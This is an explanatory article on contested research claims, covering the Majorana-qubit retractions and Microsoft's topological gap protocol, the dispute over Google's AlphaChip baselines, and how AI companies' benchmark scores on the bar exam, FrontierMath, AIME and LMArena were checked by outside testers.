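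- *Nature Communications* took more than three years to publish a warning about another 2017 paper from Delft. Mourik and Kun Zuo, who were co-authors, asked the journal to remove their names because they thought its correction inadequate. Nearly all the remaining authors objected to the warning, according to the journal's *Editorial Expression of Concern* (2025).

Access to the data improved. Since 2022, QuTech's policy has been to publish at least the raw data behind its figures and the scripts that process them. For several older papers, it has also released measurements that the figures left out, the kind of data that led to the retraction of the 2018 paper. The extended data set for that paper appeared in June 2024, more than four and a half years after Frolov and Mourik asked for the data.

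### What it cost Frolov and Mourik

Frolov and Mourik finished their analysis in March 2020 and published it a year later, in the month of the retraction. Frolov told Gizmodo that Kouwenhoven had "boosted my career" by giving him a place in his group. The two men had laughed and drunk beer together at a conference in November 2019, but by 2021 Frolov could not imagine doing so again. He also said that he had lost a grant in January 2021 because a reviewer thought the retracted Delft paper's experimental technique, which he used too, had been discredited.

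In *The multi-faceted Vincent Mourik* (2023), a profile by the German quantum research network ML4Q, Mourik said that colleagues quickly treat anyone who criticises a published paper as a whistleblower. As a result, he said, young researchers fear for their careers if they point out possible mistakes.

The university had promised to involve Frolov and Mourik in the integrity investigation but failed to do so, according to its ombudsman. The ombudsman told Delta that they had "put their reputations on the line and were then ignored", and that this left them in an unsafe position. The two also said that nobody from the University of Copenhagen had contacted them for its first, internal investigation of the *Science* paper. The editor of *Science* judged that investigation inadequate and pressed for an external one, according to Retraction Watch's *Science Majorana paper earns an expression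 of concern*.

TU Delft later asked its Integrity Board to draw lessons from the case. In *Lessen uit de Majorana-zaak* (2023), the board reported that some people involved found the official letters to accusers and accused so legalistic that they could seem threatening. It suggested exploring free legal support so that neither side would feel forced to hire expensive lawyers. The board had planned to interview both sides but decided against it, partly because their views were already public and partly to avoid reopening cases that others had judged.

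Others involved saw the outcome more favourably. Sankar Das Sarma, a co-author of the retracted paper who worked on its theory, called the episode the best example of the scientific process he had ever seen. Patrick Lee, one of the four outside physicists who judged the case, described the Delft team as "kind of sloppy" but said that coming forward had taken Frolov and Mourik courage and a lot of work. Both critics have stayed in research, Frolov at Pittsburgh and Mourik at the Jülich research centre in Germany.

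### Majorana 1 and the topological gap protocol

Microsoft stayed with Majorana qubits and in February 2025 announced the Majorana 1 chip, with a press release that went beyond the accompanying *Nature* paper. Critics objected that the paper lacked direct evidence for Majorana modes. According to Aaronson's *FAQ on Microsoft's topological qubit thing*, Chetan Nayak, who leads the Microsoft team, replied that the team had submitted the paper a year earlier, before obtaining that evidence. This explains the gap between the press release and the paper, but it also means that Microsoft announced the qubit before outsiders could examine the evidence for it.

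The paper was about measuring parity, which is whether a wire holds an even or odd number of electrons. The team connected the wire into a loop and measured its quantum capacitance, which depends on how easily charge moves in response to a voltage. The capacitance jumped at random between two values, and the pattern varied regularly with the magnetic field through the loop. Microsoft interpreted the jumps as changes in the wire's parity.

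The team used a pass-or-fail test called the topological gap protocol to find the right magnetic field and gate voltage for this measurement. According to Microsoft's *InAs-Al Hybrid Devices Passing the Topological Gap Protocol* (2023), the regions that passed had conductance peaks at both ends of the wire and a superconducting gap that closed and then reopened. The peaks also had to persist despite changes to the junctions at the wire's ends.

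A wire can meet all these conditions without containing Majorana modes. Flaws in the material can create an unrelated low-energy state at each end, while ordinary states in the middle make the gap appear to close and reopen. The wire then shows two peaks and a reopened gap, as the protocol requires. Legg, Hess and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Antipov et al., Microsoft Quantum*, showed that such a combination passes the protocol. Microsoft had reported one simulation that failed the protocol, but did not supply the parameters or data when the group asked.

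False passes matter most when Majorana modes are rare. If 20 of 1,000 combinations of settings produce the modes, a test that passes all 20 and wrongly passes 5% of the other 980 will pass 69 combinations, 49 of them false. To trust a pass, researchers therefore need to know how common the modes are, even if the test's error rate is low.

In *Comment on "InAs-Al hybrid devices passing the topological gap protocol"*, Legg (2025) argued that the protocol lacks consistent definitions of "gap" and "topological". He found that Microsoft had used different parameters for simulations and for experimental data. If so, an error rate calculated from the simulations may not apply to real devices.

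### Legg's critique and Microsoft's reply

Legg submitted his critique of the Majorana 1 paper to *Nature* on 27 March 2025. The journal accepted it almost 13 months later and published it in June 2026 with a reply from Microsoft. Legg could do the analysis because Microsoft had put the underlying conductance data online, although its paper showed only maps of where the test had passed. For one device, Microsoft's paper presented only a pass with one junction setting, but Legg reports in *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport* that the device failed with another setting in the same region.

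Legg also found two faults in the code. The plotting program highlighted only the largest region that passed. Another step, meant to compare each positive voltage with the equal negative one, instead paired readings by their position in the list. For one device the list ran from −66.18 to +63.64 microvolts, so the pairs did not match. When Legg corrected both faults for a second device, more regions passed, and the one Microsoft had used for its parity measurement was a small secondary region.

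This matters because when a reviewer asked, "Are there other regions where things didn't work out?", Microsoft answered that it had investigated the only region that passed within the range it explored. Legg argues that the paper therefore skipped the important step of checking whether the parity signal also appeared in the other regions. He sees no clear gap in the raw data and thinks quantum dots, small pockets of trapped electrons, may have caused the signal.

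In its reply, Microsoft acknowledges a "minor off-by-one-pixel bug". It says that fixing the bug changes the measured gap by less than 5 microelectronvolts at more than 96% of points and adds one new region in the second device. The region used for the parity measurement still passes. However, 5 microelectronvolts is not always negligible, since the largest gaps in the company's 2023 devices were 20 to 30 microelectronvolts.

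Microsoft's main defence is that the protocol was only a tuning tool and that the capacitance signal is itself evidence of a gap, because the regular pattern would disappear without one. The team also saw the pattern in a second device, and it disappeared when they cut the loop or lowered the magnetic field. These checks are good evidence against random noise, and Legg offers no model that reproduces the signal. But Microsoft now gives the protocol a much smaller role than it did in 2023, when it presented the protocol as a stringent test for the topological state.

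Microsoft also defends its answer to the reviewer by saying that "explored range" meant the range of its parity measurements. If so, the answer gave the reviewer little information about where the method might have failed. The company says that measuring every region that passed was outside the scope of the paper. Measuring at least the larger ones would test its interpretation better than further argument about the conductance data.

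In early June 2026, about three weeks before news of the *Nature* exchange, Microsoft announced its next chip, Majorana 2. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Microsoft's latest quantum chip is 1,000 times more reliable than its predecessor*, reports the company's claims that the chip is 1,000 times more reliable than its predecessor and keeps its quantum state for an average of 20 seconds, compared with milliseconds for conventional chips. Physicists were again sceptical, and Howlett (2026), in *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip*, described a pattern of "bold claims followed by scant evidence". A longer-lived signal would be valuable in a working qubit, but its duration alone does not show whether Majorana modes produce it.

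## Google's chip-design AI and the dispute over baselines

Google tested its chip-design AI mainly on confidential designs for its own chips, so critics had to build their own tests. Google and its critics have argued ever since about whether those tests were fair and which older methods, or baselines, the program had to beat. Google's claim had looked easier to check than the Majorana claims because others might be able to run the program, while only Microsoft and its partners had the Majorana devices.

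Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google wrote in *Nature* in June 2021 that their method took under six hours to produce chip layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics", including power use, performance and area. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

### Arranging the parts of a chip

A section, or block, of a modern chip often contains hundreds of macros, which are large ready-made components such as memory arrays. It may also contain millions of standard cells, tiny circuits that each do a simple logical operation. Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros so that they don't overlap and the standard cells fit well around them. Long wires waste power and slow signals. If too many wires have to cross the same area, it becomes congested and some wires must take detours.

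There are far too many possible arrangements to try, so placement programs rely on quick estimates of quality. A common estimate of wire length is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around the points that a wire must connect. For points at (1, 2), (4, 6) and (7, 3), the rectangle is 6 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 10. The program adds these estimates for all connections. Engineers learn the real wire length, power use and signal timing only after other software has placed the standard cells and routed the wires.

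Google used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score better. It works as follows:

1. The software groups the standard cells into clusters and divides the block into a grid.
2. A neural network places the macros one by one, each at the centre of a grid cell.
3. Another program then positions the clusters, treating the wires between components as springs.
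4. The software calculates a "proxy cost", which stands in for the final measurements.
5. It adjusts the neural network to make low-cost layouts more likely, and starts again.

In the version that critics later tested, with a density setting recommended by Google engineers, the formula was

proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

where each term is a scaled estimate and lower is better. The clusters and the grid are shortcuts. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a follow-up paper with Google co-authors, reported that shortcuts of this kind saved much time without significantly harming the quality of the feedback.

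Google pre-trained the network for 48 hours on 20 blocks, then trained it further on each new block. In the *Nature* paper, Google compared the network's layouts with those produced by human designers and by two programs. One was RePlAce, from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). The other used simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that repeatedly makes small random changes to a layout. It keeps improvements but sometimes accepts a worse layout, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck.

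### "Stronger Baselines"

The first detailed challenge came from inside Google. Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager whose job included evaluating the project, led a study called "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement". Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who co-authored the study, describes its findings in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024).

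Google's version of simulated annealing could swap, shift and mirror macros. Chatterjee's group added two more kinds of change and a better starting layout, and gave it the same computing time as reinforcement learning. The improved version usually reached a lower proxy cost in less time. The group also tested Google's method on 17 public circuits that IBM supplied for a 2004 benchmark. Its estimated wire lengths were roughly 20% longer than those of older methods. On one circuit, its wires were 60% longer than RePlAce's, partly because the coarse grid spread the small macros apart.

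Google declined to publish the study. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), an internal committee decided in 2022 that the study's conclusions were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". Goldie and colleagues say they gave the committee one-line scripts that let reinforcement learning beat the improved annealing, and that they still don't know how Chatterjee's group got its numbers. Outsiders cannot check either side's results on Google's own chips, but they can use the 17 public circuits, on which a UCSD team later reached the same conclusion as Chatterjee's group.

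### The 2023 assessment and "The False Dawn"

The UCSD team published its results as *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). The team used the code Google had released in January 2022, seven months after the *Nature* paper. Two components were available only as executable files, so the team worked out what they did and wrote its own versions. It built test blocks from three public designs, the Ariane processor (133 macros), the four-core BlackParrot processor (220) and MemPool (324). Simulated annealing, a commercial placement program from Cadence and a chip designer from IBM all outperformed Google's code.

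Andrew Kahng, the team's senior researcher, had an interest in the result because he had helped develop RePlAce. The team also built its simulated annealing program from the description in "Stronger Baselines", so the two studies were not completely independent.

Markov drew on both studies in *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023), a preprint whose peer-reviewed revision appeared in November 2024. He argued that the six-hour figure was misleading because it left out pre-training, and that Google had not disclosed how many macros its blocks contained or how skilled its human designers were. He also pointed out that the *Nature* paper reported final timing and power for the comparison with humans but not for the one with simulated annealing. These criticisms are fair, and readers can check them against the paper.

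Markov had less evidence for his more serious accusations. He wrote that Google had probably tested the network on designs too similar to those it had trained on, but he had no access to the designs. He also alleged cherry-picking and misreporting in the *Nature* paper, and repeated allegations of fraud from a lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues replied that he had failed to disclose that he had co-written one of the two studies he was weighing and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. These omissions matter because he had cited the studies' agreement as a reason to trust them.

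### Google's reply and the second assessment

Goldie and colleagues argued that the UCSD team had not tested the method described in *Nature*. The team had skipped pre-training, and Goldie and colleagues compared this to testing the game-playing program AlphaGo before it had seen a game of Go. In their own experiments on Ariane, an untrained network needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. They also objected that the team had used less computing power, stopped training too early and tested designs for outdated manufacturing processes.

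The team skipped pre-training because Google had written in its instructions for the public code that training from scratch gave results "comparable or better than the reported results in the paper". Google also had not released a pre-trained network at the time. It released one in August 2024, and the UCSD team then repeated and extended its tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025), which passed peer review that December.

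| | Google, 2021 | UCSD, 2023 | UCSD, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 blocks, 48 hours | None | Google's released network |
| Processes collecting training data | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Rounds of training | Not comparable | 200 | Usually 400 |
| Manufacturing process | 7 nm or smaller | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

To check its setup, the team ran Google's public Ariane example and got a proxy cost of 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 in Google's records. The team therefore probably wasn't running the program badly, at least on a small design.

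Google's pre-trained network achieved a proxy cost 8% to 15% lower than training from scratch in the five versions of BlackParrot and MemPool where both worked. On the 45-nanometre version of BlackParrot, pre-training cut total wire length from 47.8 to 33.2 metres. Goldie and colleagues were therefore right that the 2023 assessment had understated what their method could do. For larger designs, these results also contradict Markov's argument that pre-training mainly saved time.

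The pre-trained network still lost most of the comparisons. Simulated annealing achieved a lower proxy cost in six of nine test blocks and shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip won on proxy cost in all three versions of MemPool, which has the most standard cells, although Cadence's program produced shorter wires there. AlphaChip also had better total timing than annealing in five of the nine blocks, according to the team's results table, though the paper's text gives six.

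These are the results for the 45-nanometre BlackParrot. Total lateness adds up how far signals miss their deadlines:

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (metres) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 11 hours |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 64 hours |
| Cadence's program | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 20 minutes |
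| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 19 minutes |
| Human designer | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | Under 12 hours |

Simulated annealing got the best proxy cost but the worst timing, and the human designer got the reverse. This suggests that the proxy cost is a poor guide to the finished chip, a problem for annealing as well as AlphaChip.

Cheng and colleagues examined this further with 30 layouts of Ariane. Their correlations imply that in a pair of these layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost had shorter wires about 70% of the time but better total timing only about 55% of the time. Goldie and colleagues had objected that a similar test in 2023 used a single design and excluded layouts with high proxy costs. The new test has the same two limits, and excluding the worst layouts tends to weaken a correlation. Goldie and colleagues also pointed out that AutoDMP, a rival placement method from Nvidia,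 uses similar estimates, and that its developers found these estimates did track the final results.

The choice of score also affects the comparison with RePlAce. AlphaChip had a lower proxy cost in all nine blocks, but RePlAce produced shorter wires in six and finished within an hour on a single processor thread. RePlAce doesn't try to minimise Google's proxy cost. Markov also said that Google had misused RePlAce by running it on clusters of cells instead of individual cells. Goldie and colleagues say they corresponded extensively with Kahng before publication to make sure their settings were right.

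### Which objections remain

Cheng and colleagues overstate their case when they claim to have fully addressed all ten listed criticisms of their 2023 assessment, but they have answered most of the objection about computing power. They still used half as many data-collecting processes as Google, but they ran the program longer, and Google's researchers had reported that extra processes mainly save time. Goldie and colleagues cited an experiment in which more GPUs gave better layouts, but its largest setup had eight, the same number the UCSD team used.

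Training remains harder to judge. The team doubled Google's suggested number of training rounds and restarted failed runs, but training from scratch never succeeded on the 7-nanometre MemPool or on a test block made of four copies of Ariane. Sometimes one run succeeded and another failed on the same machine with identical settings. When the team repeated its Ariane tests to see how much results vary, annealing was better on average, but those repeats used networks trained from scratch. Nobody has published similar repeats for the pre-trained network.

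The 7-nanometre tests only partly address the complaint about outdated designs. Google's public Ariane file lacks the timing information needed for a full evaluation, so the team could compare only estimated wire lengths and proxy costs. The team evaluated final timing and power using a 7-nanometre process that academics created for research. Neither test uses a block from Google's TPUs, the AI chips for which the company developed the method.

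The new tests supported Google on one point. The 2023 assessment had found that Google's software used a rough layout from a commercial program when it grouped the standard cells, and that this shortened the wires by up to 10%. The *Nature* paper hadn't mentioned this step. Goldie and colleagues replied that leaving it out made no difference on a TPU block. The UCSD team also found no benefit from the step when it tested a 7-nanometre Ariane. Google should still have described the step, but it probably doesn't explain the program's results.

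The two sides also disagree about whether Google's engineers objected to the 2023 assessment. Markov writes that they reviewed it carefully and raised no objections. Goldie and colleagues say the engineers objected in writing and in meetings to the limited computing power and the weights in the proxy cost.

### The evidence inside Google

Google's best evidence is its own use of the method. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of one TPU in 2020, 15 of the next in 2021 and 25 blocks of a third in 2022, as well as seven blocks of a Google processor called Axion. The chipmaker MediaTek also said it had extended the method for its own chips. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls the layouts "superhuman".

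Markov suggested that Google might be using an inferior tool on unimportant blocks because the tool was its own. Goldie and colleagues called this absurd, arguing that Google cares far more about its chips than about a research paper, and said it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust. Their argument is stronger, because a chip team would be unlikely to keep using the tool on more blocks if its layouts caused problems. Continued use shows that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, and perhaps better than the human alternatives, but it doesn't show that they beat simulated annealing or a commercial program.

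Google compared its method with commercial programs in a blind study in May 2020. Engineers ranked unlabelled layouts of 20 TPU blocks, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. Against another, it won 15, lost one and tied four. The test was well designed and used the final measurements. However, Google has not published the layouts or the measurements, and it says that standard licence agreements prevent it from publicly comparing the programs. Chatterjee's lawsuit alleges that Google had obtained better layouts from commercial tools than from AlphaChip before it submitted the *Nature* paper.

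Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine, asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results but received none. Patrick Madden, a chip-placement researcher at Binghamton University, told the magazine that everyone in the field has a "secret sauce", and that public benchmarks let companies compare results without revealing their methods.

Google could do much to resolve the dispute without releasing a TPU design. The UCSD team's 7-nanometre circuits, scripts and annealing program are public, so Google could run AlphaChip on those circuits with its full computing power and publish the layouts. Cadence now lets researchers share the scripts for its tools, so others with a licence could measure the finished blocks. Testing the claim about TPUs would require Google to release some TPU blocks, perhaps in disguised form, and list the designs it used for pre-training.

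### How *Nature* handled the complaints

According to Markov, *Nature* had accepted the paper on condition that Google release its code and data. Kahng wrote a commentary for the same issue that welcomed the work and urged others to replicate it. He withdrew the commentary in 2023, after his own team had tried to replicate the work. On 20 September that year, *Nature* added an editor's note warning that the paper's performance claims "have been called into question" and that the editors were investigating.

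The investigation included a second round of peer review and ended in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote a private message from Karl Ziemelis, the journal's chief physical sciences editor, who recommended an addendum instead of a correction because there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 *Nature* published the addendum, which the paper's authors wrote, and removed the note.

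Goldie and colleagues say the journal found the concerns "entirely without merit". But the sentence they quote from Ziemelis is only about whether the paper contained errors that needed correcting, and a paper can accurately describe its experiments and still use weak baselines. Markov complained that the addendum gave results for only one more confidential block and addressed none of the main concerns. Google's release of the pre-trained network did more for outside testing than the addendum, because it let the UCSD team answer the objection about pre-training. But according to Cheng and colleagues, the code was still incomplete in November 2025, more than four years after publication.

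### Chatterjee's dismissal and lawsuit

Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). He sued under California's whistleblower-protection law, claiming that Google was trying to deceive shareholders and the public by exaggerating its AI research. In his complaint, *satrajit vs google* (2023), he described himself as well qualified to judge the work because he had a Berkeley doctorate specialising in chip-design software and had worked at Intel.

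Google argued in court that the matter was internal, as BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported. Goldie and colleagues also quote a sworn statement from a Google investigator, who said Chatterjee suspected fraud but "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". The statement weakens the accusation of fraud, but it doesn't show that his technical criticisms were wrong or explain why Google dismissed him.

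In a tentative ruling on 19 July 2023, Judge Frederick Chung rejected Google's request to dismiss Chatterjee's claims of wrongful termination and whistleblower retaliation. He found that Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim that Google fired him for refusing to take part in an unlawful act, according to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer's whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023). Google had already won dismissal of other claims. The July ruling, which appears to be the latest reported, let the case continue without deciding whether Chatterjee's allegations were true.

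Goldie and Mirhoseini, whom he had criticised, complained of persistent allegations of fraud against their research. Both left Google in August 2022, but they were working with Google DeepMind again by the time they published their reply. None of the published tests shows that they committed fraud.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results by outsiders. Other researchers have confirmed the UCSD team's results for simulated annealing, which makes that baseline more credible.

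Researchers have also continued to develop learning-based placement. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) describes seven methods that followed Google's, including one that repeatedly refines a layout, as simulated annealing does, instead of only placing macros one by one. Goldie and colleagues cite this growing field as a sign of AlphaChip's influence. But Cheng and colleagues found that most of the later papers tested their methods on old contest circuits and did not report final power or timing. These papers therefore provide little evidence about whether learning beats the best older methods on a modern chip.

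## AI benchmark scores checked by rivals and outside testers

Critics of AlphaChip had to rebuild parts of Google's program before they could test it. A benchmark score for a released language model is usually easier to check, because anyone with access can give the model the same questions. Rivals and independent testers often do so soon after a launch. Their scores can differ from the company's even when nobody has lied, because a score depends partly on how the tester ran the test.

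### How an honest score can mislead

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so its score can depend on how many attempts it gets. Pass@1 allows one attempt per question, while pass@2 counts a question as solved if either of two attempts is right. The research institute Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run and eight (17%) across both, which is its pass@2 score, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

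Another method, consensus scoring, takes the model's most common answer over many attempts. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives no particular wrong answer more than 10% of the time. A single attempt will probably fail, but the right answer will almost certainly be the most common one across 64 attempts. Users can do this without knowing the answer, but they have to pay for all 64 attempts.

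Companies also choose which results to publish. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI, when it corrected its GPT-5 launch charts, disclosed that the model's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, covered 477 of the 500 tasks. A model that solved 75% of those 477 tasks and would fail the other 23 would score about 71.5% on the full test. Leaving out those tasks could put it ahead of a competitor such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 74.5%.

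Choosing the best of several models has a similar effect. Suppose a company tests 27 variants of a model, each with a true score of 1,200, on a test with a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the top variant will score about 1,220. If the company publishes only that score, the model will appear about 20 points too strong. A fresh test of the same variant would average about 1,200.

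A model's training data may also include the test questions, or close copies of them. The model can then score well from memory, and outsiders can rarely check this because they cannot search the data. Finally, the company may test a different version from the one customers get, such as an early version given far more computing time per question or one adapted to the test.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

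In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated US bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, with 158 out of 200 for multiple-choice questions and 140 out of 200 for essays. Martínez (2024) investigated the source of the percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*.

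OpenAI gave no source for the percentile, and the exam's organisers do not publish percentiles. It likely came from a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who ran the simulated exam. They wrote that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* repeated the estimate. Martínez found that a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois fits the footnote's description, since it puts 300 points at the 90th percentile.

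But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so the same score of 298 ranks much lower among July candidates. Some July candidates are also repeating the exam, so Martínez estimated percentiles for first-time candidates and for those who passed as well. Both estimates use national data and assume scores follow a bell curve.

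| GPT-4 compared with | Overall percentile | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The overall figure for those who passed is a range because Martínez gives 45th in one place and about 48th in another. The July comparison is the fairest test of OpenAI's claim, which was about everyone who takes the exam. Removing those who failed lowers the percentile of any passing score, so the last row compares GPT-4 with people qualified to practise law, not with all test takers.

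Martínez obtained the same multiple-choice score as OpenAI but questioned how the essays were graded. OpenAI had described its percentiles as conservative, but this one was probably more than 20 points too high. GPT-4 had still improved greatly on its predecessor. The correction applies only to GPT-4, which several generations of stronger models have since replaced.

### o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark on which earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI had commissioned the problems from mathematicians and kept them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On 18 April Epoch published the results of its own test, in which the model scored about 10% (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

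Both the model and the test had changed. Epoch used a newer set of problems. OpenAI confirmed to the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, that the released o3 was a different model from the one in December. The released model also had less computing time for each answer. Elliot Glazer of Epoch said OpenAI's results had used "drastically longer reasoning time" than users could get, according to an update in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Wenda Zhou, who worked on o3 at OpenAI, told viewers that the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general, Candid.Technology reported.

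ARC Prize's results support this explanation. The December version scored 76% on its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with limited computing and 88% with much more. The released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At its high setting it returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks, too few for a reliable score. Since scores also dropped sharply on this second benchmark, run by a different organisation, OpenAI probably did not invent or miscount its FrontierMath result. But the company used the name o3 for both models, so customers could easily expect the December performance from the April product.

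Fortune (2025) and others reported in January that OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath, which most people had not known. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and can see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still preparing when it published the terms. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and did not get it until shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. According to The Decoder, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the institute should have pushed harder for openness, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

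Outsiders cannot check a verbal promise, but on Tier 4, a harder set of problems that Epoch added later, they can compare a model's scores on the problems OpenAI has and those it doesn't. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 problems to which the company had solutions (18%) and ten of the 20 that Epoch had withheld (50%), according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. A model that had memorised solutions should do better on the first group. The withheld problems may have been easier, and the test did not cover o3, but the result gives no reason to suspect that OpenAI exploited its access.

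In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that by June Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. So neither of o3's scores can be compared directly with scores on the current version.

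The best models now have little room left to improve on FrontierMath. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected Tier 4, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). The same month Epoch introduced a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains that a model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. This avoids the earlier worry about who had seen the solutions, because nobody had any when Epoch chose the problems.

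### Grok 3's chart

OpenAI employees publicly objected to a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI, which launched its Grok 3 model in February 2025. The chart showed scores on AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition for school students. They objected because it included consensus scores over 64 attempts for xAI's own models but gave none for OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

Data Phoenix reported that, with one attempt per question, Grok 3 scored 77.3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini scored 82, compared with 86.6 for o3-mini-high. The AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so Grok 3 was about three questions behind o3-mini-high. xAI had published its one-attempt scores in the same announcement, so OpenAI's staff could make the comparison without running any tests.

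Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called the accusation "completely wrong". He said xAI had "just used the same method you guys used" and posted a chart of results on the previous year's competition, according to LatestLY. If OpenAI had used consensus scores in the same way, its employees were criticising their own company's practice, but comparing 64 attempts with one would be no fairer.

xAI's more recent practice looks better. Its launch page for Grok 4.6 in August 2026 had a table of ten benchmarks in which competitors led on seven, according to the blog post Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026). For rival models, xAI used the best score that it could find, whether or not the rival had reported it. There is no evidence that the complaints of 2025 caused this change.

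### Private testing on LMArena

LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, asks visitors to enter a question and choose the better of two anonymous answers. It turns their votes into scores with a formula like the one used to rank chess players. If models A and B have scores a and b, the chance that voters prefer A is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Voters prefer the higher-ranked model about 53% of the time when it leads by 20 points, and about 64% of the time when it leads by 100. Small leads could matter commercially because the site's ranking of AI models had become the best known.

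In April 2025 Meta ranked high on LMArena with a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to please voters. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was not the standard release, in a statement that Willison (2025) reposted. LMArena added the public version to its site and promised to update its rules. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini.

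Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the month before the Llama 4 release, and that Google had tested ten between January and March. Companies could see each variant's score and did not have to publish it. Several of the researchers, including Singh and Nan, worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had its own models on the site. They disclosed this and said they had begun the study after noticing that the site was showing visitors one of Cohere's models less often than the researchers expected. Their co-authors included researchers at Princeton, Stanford and MIT.

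To measure the effect of luck, the team submitted the same Cohere model twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the difference was only noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism that a company can keep the luckier score and discard the other. In a second test, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

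Singh and colleagues were less convincing about the size of the gain. They report that testing ten variants adds about 100 points in a simulation, but elsewhere that testing 20 adds about 50, even though more variants should add more points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If Cohere's margins of error are the usual 95% intervals, its tests had a standard error of about 10 points. Luck alone would then raise the best of 27 such tests by the 20 points calculated above, or by less if each variant received more votes.

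LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If a model starts 20 points too high, the excess falls to about 10 points once it has received as many new votes as it started with, and to about two points after nine times as many. The bias thus has little lasting effect on a model's score, but companies and reporters pay most attention to the score when a model launches.

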